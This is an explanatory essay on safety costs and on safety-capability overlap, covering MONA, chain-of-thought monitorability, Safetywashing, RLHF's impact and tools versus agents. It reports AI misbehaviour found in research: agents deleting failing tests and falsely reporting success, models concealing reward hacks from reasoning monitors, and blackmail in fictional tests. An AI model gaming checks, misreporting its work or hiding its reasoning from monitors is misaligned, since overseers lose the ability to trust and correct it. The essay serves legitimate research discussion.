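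The system saves computation because the thorough check seldom runs. If the check adds 25% to the computation for an answer but runs on only 2% of conversations, it adds 0.5% on average, and the probe adds very little. The paper reports that the final system needed one-fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads each whole exchange, and that it refused 0.05% of real traffic in its first week. The 40-fold saving does not apply to the older system's 23.7%, because the paper compared the final system with a different design. Testers also found fewer serious weaknesses per thousand attempts in the final system than in the other three designs.

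The extra computation a safety method needs can fall quickly once a company has a reason to reduce it. Anthropic had a reason because it was already running the classifiers for paying customers, and each percentage point of computation cost it money. But a method that no company uses gets much less engineering work to make it efficient.

### Limiting how far ahead a model plans

In reinforcement learning, a model normally gets credit for an early action if that action leads to a high reward later. This teaches it to plan, but it can also teach it to set up an opportunity to cheat and then take it. Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets a reward if the program passes. If its programs pass weak tests 95% of the time and thorough ones 60% of the time, it will learn to write weak tests.

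*MONA* (2025), from Google DeepMind, removes this incentive. For an action at time t, ordinary training tries to maximise

r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. MONA instead maximises

r_t + a_t,

where a_t is an overseer's approval, a judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.8 and weak tests 0.3, the model learns to write thorough ones, even though they will lower its later reward. The model also has no reason to learn a plan that the overseer can't follow, because such a plan earns no extra approval.

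Under MONA, the overseer's judgement limits how well the model can plan. Suppose an unusual design would make the program twice as fast, but the overseer rates it 0.4 and the conventional design 0.7. With ordinary training, the model might discover through trial and error that the unusual design works, whereas MONA would steer it towards the conventional one. The loss in performance should be small when the overseer is a good judge, and grow as models become able to find better plans than their overseers would recognise. MONA also requires a person or another model to judge each step.

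The paper tested MONA on two-step tasks with language models and on longer tasks in simple grid worlds. MONA prevented cheating that ordinary training had produced. But the researchers designed these tasks so that planning ahead would lead to cheating, so they test the safety benefit well without showing much about how far MONA reduces performance on other work. It would reduce performance most on long projects where much of the value comes from plans that nobody had thought of, and small experiments can't reproduce such projects. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, which the researchers consider easier to deal with.

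### Why readable reasoning could become expensive

A reasoning model usually writes its reasoning, or chain of thought, in ordinary language, so people and other models can read it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls this a boon for safety researchers. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might write in its chain of thought that it will delete the failing test, then report that every test passes.

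OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that reading a model's reasoning can catch reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score its work, far more effectively than watching only its actions and answers. GPT-4o, an older model, could monitor a more capable reasoning model this way. But a model's reasoning can leave out important information. When Anthropic added hints to questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using them only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

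Keeping a model's reasoning readable sacrifices little performance now because today's models reason well in words, but this may change. At each step, a model calculates a long list of numbers and then converts it into one token. Choosing among 131,072 possible tokens conveys at most 17 bits of information, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072. A list of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. A model that passed these numbers directly to its next step could in principle keep several half-formed ideas at once and need fewer steps.

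No one knows how much computation this would save. Most of the extra information may be useless, and developers would have no written examples of such reasoning to train on. *Scaling "Thinking"*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with a technical lead on Google's Gemini 2.5, discusses whether interpretability (the study of a model's internal calculations) could make hidden reasoning safe. If it could, developers might be able to use the more efficient method without losing oversight, but for now it is much easier to oversee a model by reading its reasoning as text.

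Competition can also make reasoning less readable even when models still reason in words. Tokens cost money, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's model averaged 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Penalising long reasoning during training is an obvious way to reduce that cost. In an experiment described in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, a model that had to keep track of coin flips under such a penalty began to use abbreviations so short that readers could no longer follow its reasoning.

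### Measuring the monitorability tax

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tried to estimate how much performance a model loses when its reasoning stays readable. Its researchers built 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments in all, to see whether a monitor could predict behavior such as deception or reliance on a hint. The main score in the full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, is roughly the share of bad cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

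Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. The researchers also trained a family of models with up to about a 100-fold difference in pretraining compute, and compared them at equal ability in maths, science and coding. They found that a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model would be nearly as capable and much easier to monitor, but would need more computation for each answer. OpenAI calls this a monitorability tax.

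Suppose a large model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens per answer, so each answer costs $0.02. If a small model costs $4 per million tokens but needs 8,000 per answer, each answer costs $0.032, which is 60% more. The customer may also wait longer for the small model's answer, and OpenAI's comparison left out waiting time.

The tax may grow as models do, because larger models do more computation per token and so can do more of their thinking without writing it down. However, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning did not noticeably harm monitorability in two of its large training runs, though it warned that much larger runs might. It also trained each model in the family only once, so some differences between them could be due to chance.

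Developers can avoid part of the cost by monitoring selectively. OpenAI's researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done something "sketchy", and gave the monitor the models' reasoning in response. This made monitoring more accurate, and a developer would pay for the extra tokens only for answers that needed a closer look.

OpenAI has since promised to report monitorability in the documents it publishes with new frontier reasoning models, as long as it relies on this kind of monitoring. It has added results for older models from o3 to GPT-5.4. If other companies do the same, outsiders could see whether readability declines as competition intensifies.

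But these tests can be developed too late to check a model before its release. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet. A model with this skill could more easily leave incriminating things out of its reasoning.

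### Google's misapplied penalty

*CoT Monitoring* found that agents became more capable and better aligned after a small amount of training to keep bad behaviour out of their reasoning. With more of this training, however, they learned to hide their intentions and continued to cheat. A developer that wants to keep reasoning informative may therefore have to give up an easy improvement in capability and alignment.

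During a small Google training run that was not part of any product, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, but features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

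If actual hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that checked only the reasoning would have shown a slight drop in hacking, even though hacking had increased.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model learned.

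OpenAI also accidentally graded some models' reasoning, but concluded after an investigation that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. A reviewer at Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, was mostly convinced, and wrote in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. Strong pressure on the reasoning probably does more harm than weak or occasional pressure, but two accidents at different companies aren't enough to show how much pressure is harmful.

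### When a small cost decides adoption

The leading models' scores are so close that losing one or two points can change their order. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, gave Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra 53 points each on its intelligence index, and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol 52. A safety method that lowered Argon's score by two points would have put it behind both OpenAI models.

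The same scores give a rough idea of how long it takes to gain a point. Google's previous model in the same class had scored 30 and was a little over seven months old. A gain of 23 points in that time is about one point every nine or ten days. A two-point loss therefore sets the company back by about three weeks, which is a short delay for a large reduction in risk. But a company in a close race may lose a launch, some customers and good press coverage in those weeks.

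Small performance losses also add up. If ten safety methods each reduced performance by 1%, a model with all ten would perform about 10% worse. The team behind each method could truthfully call its own loss negligible, and a product manager could still object to the total.

Small differences in computation probably matter less than small differences in scores, at least for the most capable models. Argon cost $1.99 per task on the index, Astra $3.26 and Sol about $0.74, so customers choosing between them would be unlikely to notice a safeguard that added 1%. An increase of 24% would be noticeable. Google's launch discount had already halved Argon's price, though, so companies can accept large changes in revenue to attract customers, but they may be less willing to accept them for a safeguard that customers don't value.

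### Methods that nobody has tried at full scale

Published figures probably understate how much many safety methods would reduce performance, because companies first test and deploy those that reduce it least. Suppose researchers propose 20 methods that would reduce performance by 1%, 2% and so on up to 20%. If a company scales up only those that reduce it by 5% or less, the average reduction it publishes will be 3%, although the average for all 20 is 10.5%.

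Small trials don't fully solve this problem. MONA's performance penalty should be greatest where a model plans better than its overseer, which was rare among 2025 models. Safety methods can also interfere with one another, but most experiments add only one method to a model.

Some figures instead overstate the loss. DirectRefusal's 31-point drop came from ten minutes of crude training, which produced a model no company would sell. Untried methods also haven't had the engineering that so greatly reduced the overhead of Anthropic's classifiers. A large loss or overhead in an early paper is therefore a weak reason to abandon a method, especially if nobody has yet tried to reduce it.

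No one knows how well a frontier model would perform if it reasoned in numbers instead of readable text, and finding out would require training one. A cautious developer may not want to do this, since a good result would tempt it and its rivals to switch. The first company to find out may well be one that has already decided to give up readable reasoning.

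## Statistical studies of how far safety and capability research overlap

Researchers study how safety and capability move together across the field by comparing many models on standard tests, called benchmarks, or by classifying large numbers of papers. These studies describe what people have already done, so they can't establish what would have happened if developers or researchers had made other choices.

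### How "Safetywashing" measured the overlap

Companies often report safety benchmarks when they release a model. If a benchmark mainly rewards general ability, a company can raise its score by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how many benchmarks allow this.

They tested 26 chat models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, on 12 capability benchmarks covering maths, medical knowledge, common sense and reasoning. They rescaled the results on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most:

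capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

Here z is a model's rescaled result on a benchmark, w is that benchmark's weight, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. With two positively correlated benchmarks, both weights would be about 0.71. A model 1.2 standard deviations above average on one and 0.8 above on the other would score about 1.4 (0.71 × 1.2 + 0.71 × 0.8).

This one number accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Among base models, which are pretrained but not trained as assistants, their order by this number was almost the same as their order by training compute, with a correlation of 96.5%.

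Ren and colleagues then ran the safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated each one's Spearman correlation with the capability score. This kind of correlation compares only rankings. For n models without ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The capability scores in this small example are real, but the safety results are invented:

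| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B Instruct | 4.58 | 62% | 48% |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 1.10 | 45% | 71% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 0.54 | 51% | 40% |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | −1.86 | 38% | 83% |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat | −7.56 | 29% | 55% |

For truthfulness, the rank differences are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 90%. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the differences are 3, 0, 2, 3 and 2, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −30%. A company could probably improve its truthfulness score just by releasing a larger model, but not its jailbreak score.

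### What correlated with capability in 2024

About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to correlate strongly with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
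|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists them | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids ethical violations in text adventure games | −53% |
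| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

More capable models knew more about ethics but behaved worse in the text games. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge mostly measure capability, while tests of how a model tends to act may not. They also warn against relying on this or any other intuitive distinction without checking how scores correlate with capability.

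How a safety benchmark is scored can affect its overlap with capability as much as its subject does. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, while one that is right 90% of the time and always states 100% confidence is overconfident. Yet the overconfident model does better on a common measure called the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. It scores 0.10 against the calibrated model's 0.24, and lower is better. In the study, Brier scores on a knowledge test had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

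### Why a correlated property can still matter

If a benchmark captures a real safety property and correlates strongly with capability, ordinary capability progress will probably improve that property. Safety researchers then have reason to expect less from working on it themselves, but the property still matters. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records needs accurate summaries, whether the accuracy comes from safety research or capability research.

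Ordinary progress may also be too slow. Suppose three generations of a model, each more capable than the last, give dangerous medical advice in 8%, 6% and 5% of difficult cases. The rank correlation between safety and capability is then perfect, but it doesn't show how large the improvements are or whether a 5% rate is acceptable.

Readers commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the paper by some of its authors, argued that the spread of scores also matters. If all models score between 70% and 71% on a benchmark, the correlation with capabilities could be perfect, but no company would gain much by advertising the difference. A co-author agreed, and also agreed that a safety method might still produce a large improvement on such a benchmark.

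A benchmark can also miss the property that people care about. For example, a model could score higher on a test of moral knowledge and still become more willing to deceive. Even when greater capability improves one safety property, it can increase other dangers. The WMDP results are the clearest example, because the knowledge that makes a model a better biology tutor also makes it more useful to someone building a weapon.

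Ren and colleagues strongly criticize scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Scores on two datasets used in this research, QuALITY and GPQA, correlate strongly with capability, and they conclude that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged capability research. That conclusion seems too strong. Researchers made GPQA difficult to test whether people can get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do. For that purpose, the model's own score matters less than whether the supervisor can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Ren and colleagues reply that people have usually stopped following agreements to use a benchmark only in a particular way once it became popular.

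### Later replications and criticism

The correlations in *Safetywashing* describe a particular set of models. One commenter argued that newer models tend to be both more capable and better protected because their developers had more safety research to use. The correlation between safety and capability might therefore reflect that research rather than an effect of capability itself, and it could disappear if developers stopped the safety work. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing more models with strong safeguards. adamk, a co-author, agreed that the correlations don't show causes and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point.

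The estimates are also imprecise because they are based on only 26 models. By a standard approximation, the uncertainty range for a measured correlation of 40% is about 0 to 70%, and the true range is probably wider because many of the models came from the same few developers.

Small samples of models can give misleading correlations. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. Among the first seven, models that were better at recognising harmless activity seemed less likely to refuse harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was +0.02 among 18 models. A quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

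Their results also depended on the scoring rule. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe actions in records of agent activity, the correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 for balanced accuracy but only 0.16 for the share of harmless records correctly cleared. On R-Judge's headline measure, a model that always answered "unsafe" scored higher than five real models.

Another benchmark, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The small Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of the 18 models, which may partly reflect an inability to complete the tasks. A negative correlation between capability and safety scores can therefore mean that stronger models are more willing to do harm, or only that they are better at whatever they attempt.

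Developers' choices seem to matter as well. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores had quite different safety scores depending on who made them. After adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. These figures come from only seven developers and don't show which of their practices were responsible, but they are evidence against the idea that a model's safety follows automatically from its capability.

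The largest follow-up supports part of the 2024 result. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. After excluding eight benchmarks that hardly separated the models or had formatting problems, it found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests of the same property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation with capability was strongly negative. The main findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

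Tests of refusal and over-refusal were an exception. General capability did not explain either result well, but models that refused harmful requests more often usually refused harmless ones more often too. A company that reported only its model's refusal rate on harmful requests could therefore look safer by making the model less useful.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same answer format often agreed more than benchmarks that measured the same property. This could have inflated some of the 2024 correlations, because many of the capability tests and several of the safety tests used multiple-choice questions. It can't explain all of them, because MT-Bench, in which another model grades written answers, had a correlation of 79%.

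BBQ is a bias benchmark with questions such as which of two people is strong, when the passage says only that both go to the gym. Models' accuracy on it was more closely related to their scores on reasoning tests than to their scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for reporting one part of BBQ as a safety measure. Their warning still applied two years later, when Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result in commercial model releases.

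The same problem arises for persuasion, a danger that benchmarks are only starting to cover. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites a large study with human participants in which larger models were more persuasive, but mostly because they were better at basics such as staying on topic.

### How often safety research needs a frontier model

Benchmarks compare the properties of finished models. An analysis from 2026 looked instead at the research itself, to test the claim that safety researchers need the most capable systems. The analyst collected 521 papers and blog posts published between 2019 and 2025 from three annual reviews of technical AI safety. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then judged how much each one's main result depended on frontier capability. It left 44 unscored for lack of evidence and sorted the other 477 as follows:

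| Dependence on capability | Number | Share of all scored work | Share of highly cited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed no frontier model | 307 | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Stronger models helped | 157 | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Depended on frontier access | 13 | 2.7% | 7.3% |

A paper that used a frontier model did not go in the last row if a weaker model also showed its result. In one well-known experiment, researchers gave the leading models of 2025, and weaker ones such as DeepSeek-R1, a chance to blackmail someone in a fictional company. The weaker models also resorted to blackmail, so the classifier put the paper in the middle row. It put OpenAI's paper on teaching o1 to reason about written safety rules in the last row, because o1 was at the frontier and no weaker model in the paper established the result.

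The need for frontier models varied widely between subfields. None of the 43 theory papers needed one, nor did 86.5% of the 104 papers on interpretability. Stronger models helped with 62.5% of the work on evaluations and benchmarks. Research on controlling and monitoring untrusted models had the largest share that depended on frontier access, at 8.9%, which makes sense because a model too weak to evade a monitor is a poor test of it.

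Anthropic and OpenAI's leaders argued in 2023 that safety research benefits from frontier models. Highly cited work does use stronger models more, which supports their argument, but few papers depended on frontier access. The share was 6.1% among papers with at least one author at a frontier developer and 1.1% among other papers. The share that depended on frontier access also fell, from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025.

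### Weaknesses of the count

The analyst checked ten of the classifier's scores by hand and agreed with five. All five disagreements were about whether stronger models had helped or hadn't been needed, so the 32.9% is rough and probably too high. The check provides little evidence about the 2.7%. Even if one in ten papers depended on frontier access and the classifier had missed them all, a random sample of ten would include no such paper about 35% of the time.

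In a more reassuring test, the analyst had the model score the same 100 papers under three sets of instructions. It put none of them in the frontier-dependent group under the normal or stricter instructions, and 5% under instructions that favoured that answer. Frontier dependence is therefore probably rare among these papers, though a different definition could double the figure.

Citations are a poor measure of importance because they partly reflect publicity, and a paper about a famous new model gets a lot of it. Papers involving frontier developers made up 36.3% of the work with known authorship but 52.0% of the highly cited work, which could be due to better access, better researchers or more attention. The 7.3% figure also represents only seven papers.

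The most serious problem is that the sample includes only published work. Suppose 40 of 100 worthwhile projects need frontier access, but researchers can get it for only four. If they complete and publish those four and the other 60, about 6% of the published work will depend on frontier access, though 40% of the worthwhile projects did. Developers may also keep their most frontier-dependent research private. The count is good evidence that a lot of safety research can be done without frontier access, but weak evidence of how much researchers lose by not having it.

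Safety work that doesn't need a frontier model can still depend on earlier progress in capabilities. The models that were good enough for the blackmail experiment in 2025 would have been well ahead of anything available in 2020. Before 2023, 88% of the scored work needed no frontier model. That figure fell to 61% in 2023, probably because capable chat models had given researchers new behaviour to study, and it has changed little since. A pause in capability research now would leave most kinds of safety work possible, but a pause in 2019 would have prevented some of the work in this sample.

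### Did training on human preferences speed up the race?

Capability spillover is harder to measure, because it depends on what other people would have done. The main dispute is about RLHF, which Christiano helped develop at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), two months after ChatGPT's release.

He argued that researchers need to implement simple solutions before they can make much progress on harder problems. Few people would work on the ways RLHF might eventually fail if nobody had shown that it worked at all. More ambitious methods, such as debate between AI systems, use the same technical components. He accepted that RLHF made models more useful but thought it had done little for developers' revenue by then, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He guessed that all his work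 on RLHF and early language models had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by perhaps a few days.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, a critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the critic estimated that it led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. GPT-3 had been available for well over a year, yet no other capability-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system. Anthropic had, but many of its staff came from OpenAI.

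Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and built on a better underlying model. The public had not noticed how good language models had become, and would have found out soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out.

The available comparisons don't settle this. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate highly rated answers and the next with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest improvement, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users in early 2023 and apparently wasn't trained with RLHF. Others in the discussion blamed poor training data, and nobody outside Microsoft knew for certain how the company had trained the model.

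Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the numbers than their language suggested. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2–5%. Christiano accepted that, and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. All these figures are guesses. The critic also worried about ChatGPT drawing more companies into the race. In several of the formal models, extra competitors make every firm take more risk, so that effect could matter more than AGI arriving a few weeks sooner.

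### What each side has to assume

RLHF could have done much harm only if it had no good substitute and developers who cared only about products were slow to adopt it. Christiano thought the second condition unlikely because he believed the team behind ChatGPT specialised in reinforcement learning and would have tried something similar anyway. The critic objected that the team's leader was concerned about safety and might have held back if someone had warned him that RLHF would remove a commercial obstacle.

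Christiano's defence also assumes that others would soon have developed RLHF anyway. If so, his work did little to speed up the race, but it might seem to have done little for safety either. Christiano replied that most research has its effect by making things happen sooner. He and his colleagues worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, so safety researchers could have gained several years, while companies gained much less because they would have developed it once they needed it.

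This is consistent, but it assumes that safety researchers used those years well. Christiano conceded that most of the work meant to build on RLHF did not succeed even with models as large as GPT-3. He had expected some of it to work on models about a hundred times smaller than it turned out to need. He thought the most convincing argument that the early work had achieved little was that researchers could have waited and spent the time on methods suited to small models.

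### When safety research makes deployment more dangerous

There is a more general argument that safety research can increase risk even without making models more capable. A company won't release a system it expects to ruin the company. If research makes the system somewhat safer, the company may release it even though the remaining risk is far too high for everyone else.

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and research reduces this to 8%. The company will accept anything below 10%, because it ignores most of the harm to outsiders, so it releases the improved system. The research has raised the risk to the public from zero to 8% if the company would never have released the original, but lowered it from 20% to 8% if the company would have released the original anyway.

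More generally, let q be the probability that the company would have released the original system. The risk without the research is 20% × q, so the research reduces risk whenever q is above 40%. Competition probably raises q, because a company that fears a rival is less willing to wait. The argument against the research is therefore weakest in a fierce race, where companies would release dangerous systems anyway, and strongest where caution or regulation holds them back.

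How systems fail also matters. If dangers grow gradually, fixing small failures should make large ones less likely. But if a system behaves well until it becomes capable of something much worse, fixing the small failures might only remove the warnings. For example, a household robot that sometimes injured children would not sell. Research that stopped the injuries could make it profitable, and the profits could fund a more capable successor with a much more serious, undiscovered fault. Critics of RLHF similarly complain that it hides bad behaviour without removing the cause. Christiano answered that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that developers who lacked it would cover up the same problems with cruder fixes.

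This argument applies to some research more than others. Companies have commercial reasons to fix visible failures, so an outside researcher who helps them may mainly speed up a product's release. Work on problems that arise only in much more powerful systems is less likely to happen without outside support, and it does less to help sell today's products. Research that reveals a danger can also delay a release.

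Another version of the argument concerns which companies use the research. If new safeguards are slow or expensive and no law requires them, only careful developers will adopt them, so reckless ones may take the lead. This assumes that safeguards slow a company down more than they help it, which is doubtful for safeguards that customers want. Where the assumption holds, supporters of the argument propose making the safeguards compulsory for every developer, so they want more money to go to policy work.

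## How researchers judge whether an approach will be overtaken

Safety researchers have to guess which of their methods will still be useful on models that don't exist yet. If they guess wrong, they may spend years on a method that nobody can use by the time dangerous systems arrive, or abandon one that would have worked.

### Three kinds of displacement

Sometimes a new general-purpose model outperforms a specialised tool, such as a threat detector. The detector's developers have wasted some effort, but the public is still protected, probably better than before.

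Developers may also adopt a model design that the method doesn't work on. For example, monitors that read a model's written reasoning would stop working if developers switched to models that reason in numbers instead of text. This is worse for safety, because developers would still need monitoring but would have no replacement for the monitor.

Finally, AI may do the research itself. A person could spend three years on a question that an AI system will be able to answer in a week by the time they finish. The answer is equally valuable whoever finds it, so whether the three years were well spent depends on when people needed the answer and whether they can trust the AI's version.

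### Five questions about a method

Researchers who try to predict displacement mostly ask some version of these questions:

1. Does the method improve with scale, meaning with larger models and more compute?
2. Does it survive a change in how developers train their models?
3. Can systems built this way match rivals on tasks that customers value?
4. Would companies do the work anyway?
5. Can the work wait until AI systems can do it?

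A method that improves with scale can overtake one that is better today but doesn't improve. Suppose a team would need three years to build a detector that misses 10% of dangerous messages. A general model misses 30% now, but its miss rate halves with each tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. The general model would then reach 10% in a little over two and a half years and overtake the detector before the team finished building it.

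A change in training can make a method obsolete even if it scales well. For example, methods that read a model's reasoning depend on developers keeping that reasoning readable. Methods that examine the model's internal activity depend less on that choice, but may need rebuilding for each new model.

Competitiveness matters most for proposals to build AI differently, because a company that adopts an uncompetitive design loses customers. A test that a company runs once before release only has to be affordable.

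An outside researcher adds little by working on a method that companies would develop anyway, even if the method is very useful. Christiano defended his work on RLHF partly on the grounds that others would soon have developed it without him.

Whether work can wait depends on how soon AI systems will be able to do it and how soon people need the result. Researchers can measure the first by giving an AI agent the question behind an unpublished paper, which it can't look up, and having the paper's human authors grade its answer.

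### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for expecting an approach to be overtaken is in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge. Most researchers work as if the available computation were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. For example, a company whose compute grows fourfold a year has 64 times as much after three years.

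Sutton gives four historical cases. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use people's understanding of the game. About 20 years later, search combined with learning from self-play made earlier efforts to encode human knowledge of Go irrelevant. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks that learn their own features have replaced programs that looked for edges and other features researchers had chosen.

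In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton describes a recurring pattern in AI research. Researchers build human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first and satisfies them, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search or learning. He recommends building systems that can make discoveries rather than systems that contain what people have already discovered.

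This record may not carry over to safety. In all four cases, researchers had a score that measured what they wanted, such as games won or words recognised correctly, so they could use more computation to improve it. Safety researchers often have no such score. If developers train a model to do well on a test of honesty, it may learn to be honest or learn which answers score well, and extra computation makes it better at either.

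Chess researchers were trying to build a stronger program, so building one solved their problem. A more capable general model still has to be supervised, and may be harder to supervise. A method for detecting deception might also be needed before a particular model is released, whereas nobody was harmed by the decades it took to develop good speech recognition.

Sutton also chose cases that fit his argument, and even in these, the successful methods use some human ideas. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image. People built convolution into these networks because they knew an object can appear anywhere in a picture.

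Sutton's lesson probably applies to safety work with a good measure of success, such as classifying dangerous requests. Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks improve with general capability, which also suggests that ordinary progress will overtake some methods. For other safety work, Sutton's argument is a reason to prefer methods that can use more computation, but not to expect that computation alone will make systems safe.

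### Tools and agents

One proposal for making AI safe is to build systems that answer questions but don't act. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called such a system a tool and gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky thought a very capable tool would be extremely useful and have no reason to trick anyone.

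The essayist Gwern Branwen predicts in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents, for two reasons. The first is economic. As AI gets faster, waiting for a person's approval puts a tool at a greater disadvantage. Suppose an AI system takes one minute to propose an action and a person takes one minute to approve it. Making the AI ten times faster cuts the total from 120 seconds to 66, which is 1.8 times as fast. If the company also removes the person, the total falls to 6 seconds, which is 20 times as fast.

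Human involvement may also stop adding much safety. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, the human players chose most of the moves at first. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen's second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to know at which of 1,024 doses a drug becomes toxic. A system that picks each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and finish in 10 tests. If someone has to fix all the tests in advance, finding the answer with certainty takes 1,023 tests. A person could run the 10 tests on a tool's advice, but would again slow the process down.

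Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. This holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also covers only performance, so a buyer who has to pay for accidents might still prefer a slightly worse tool. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there."

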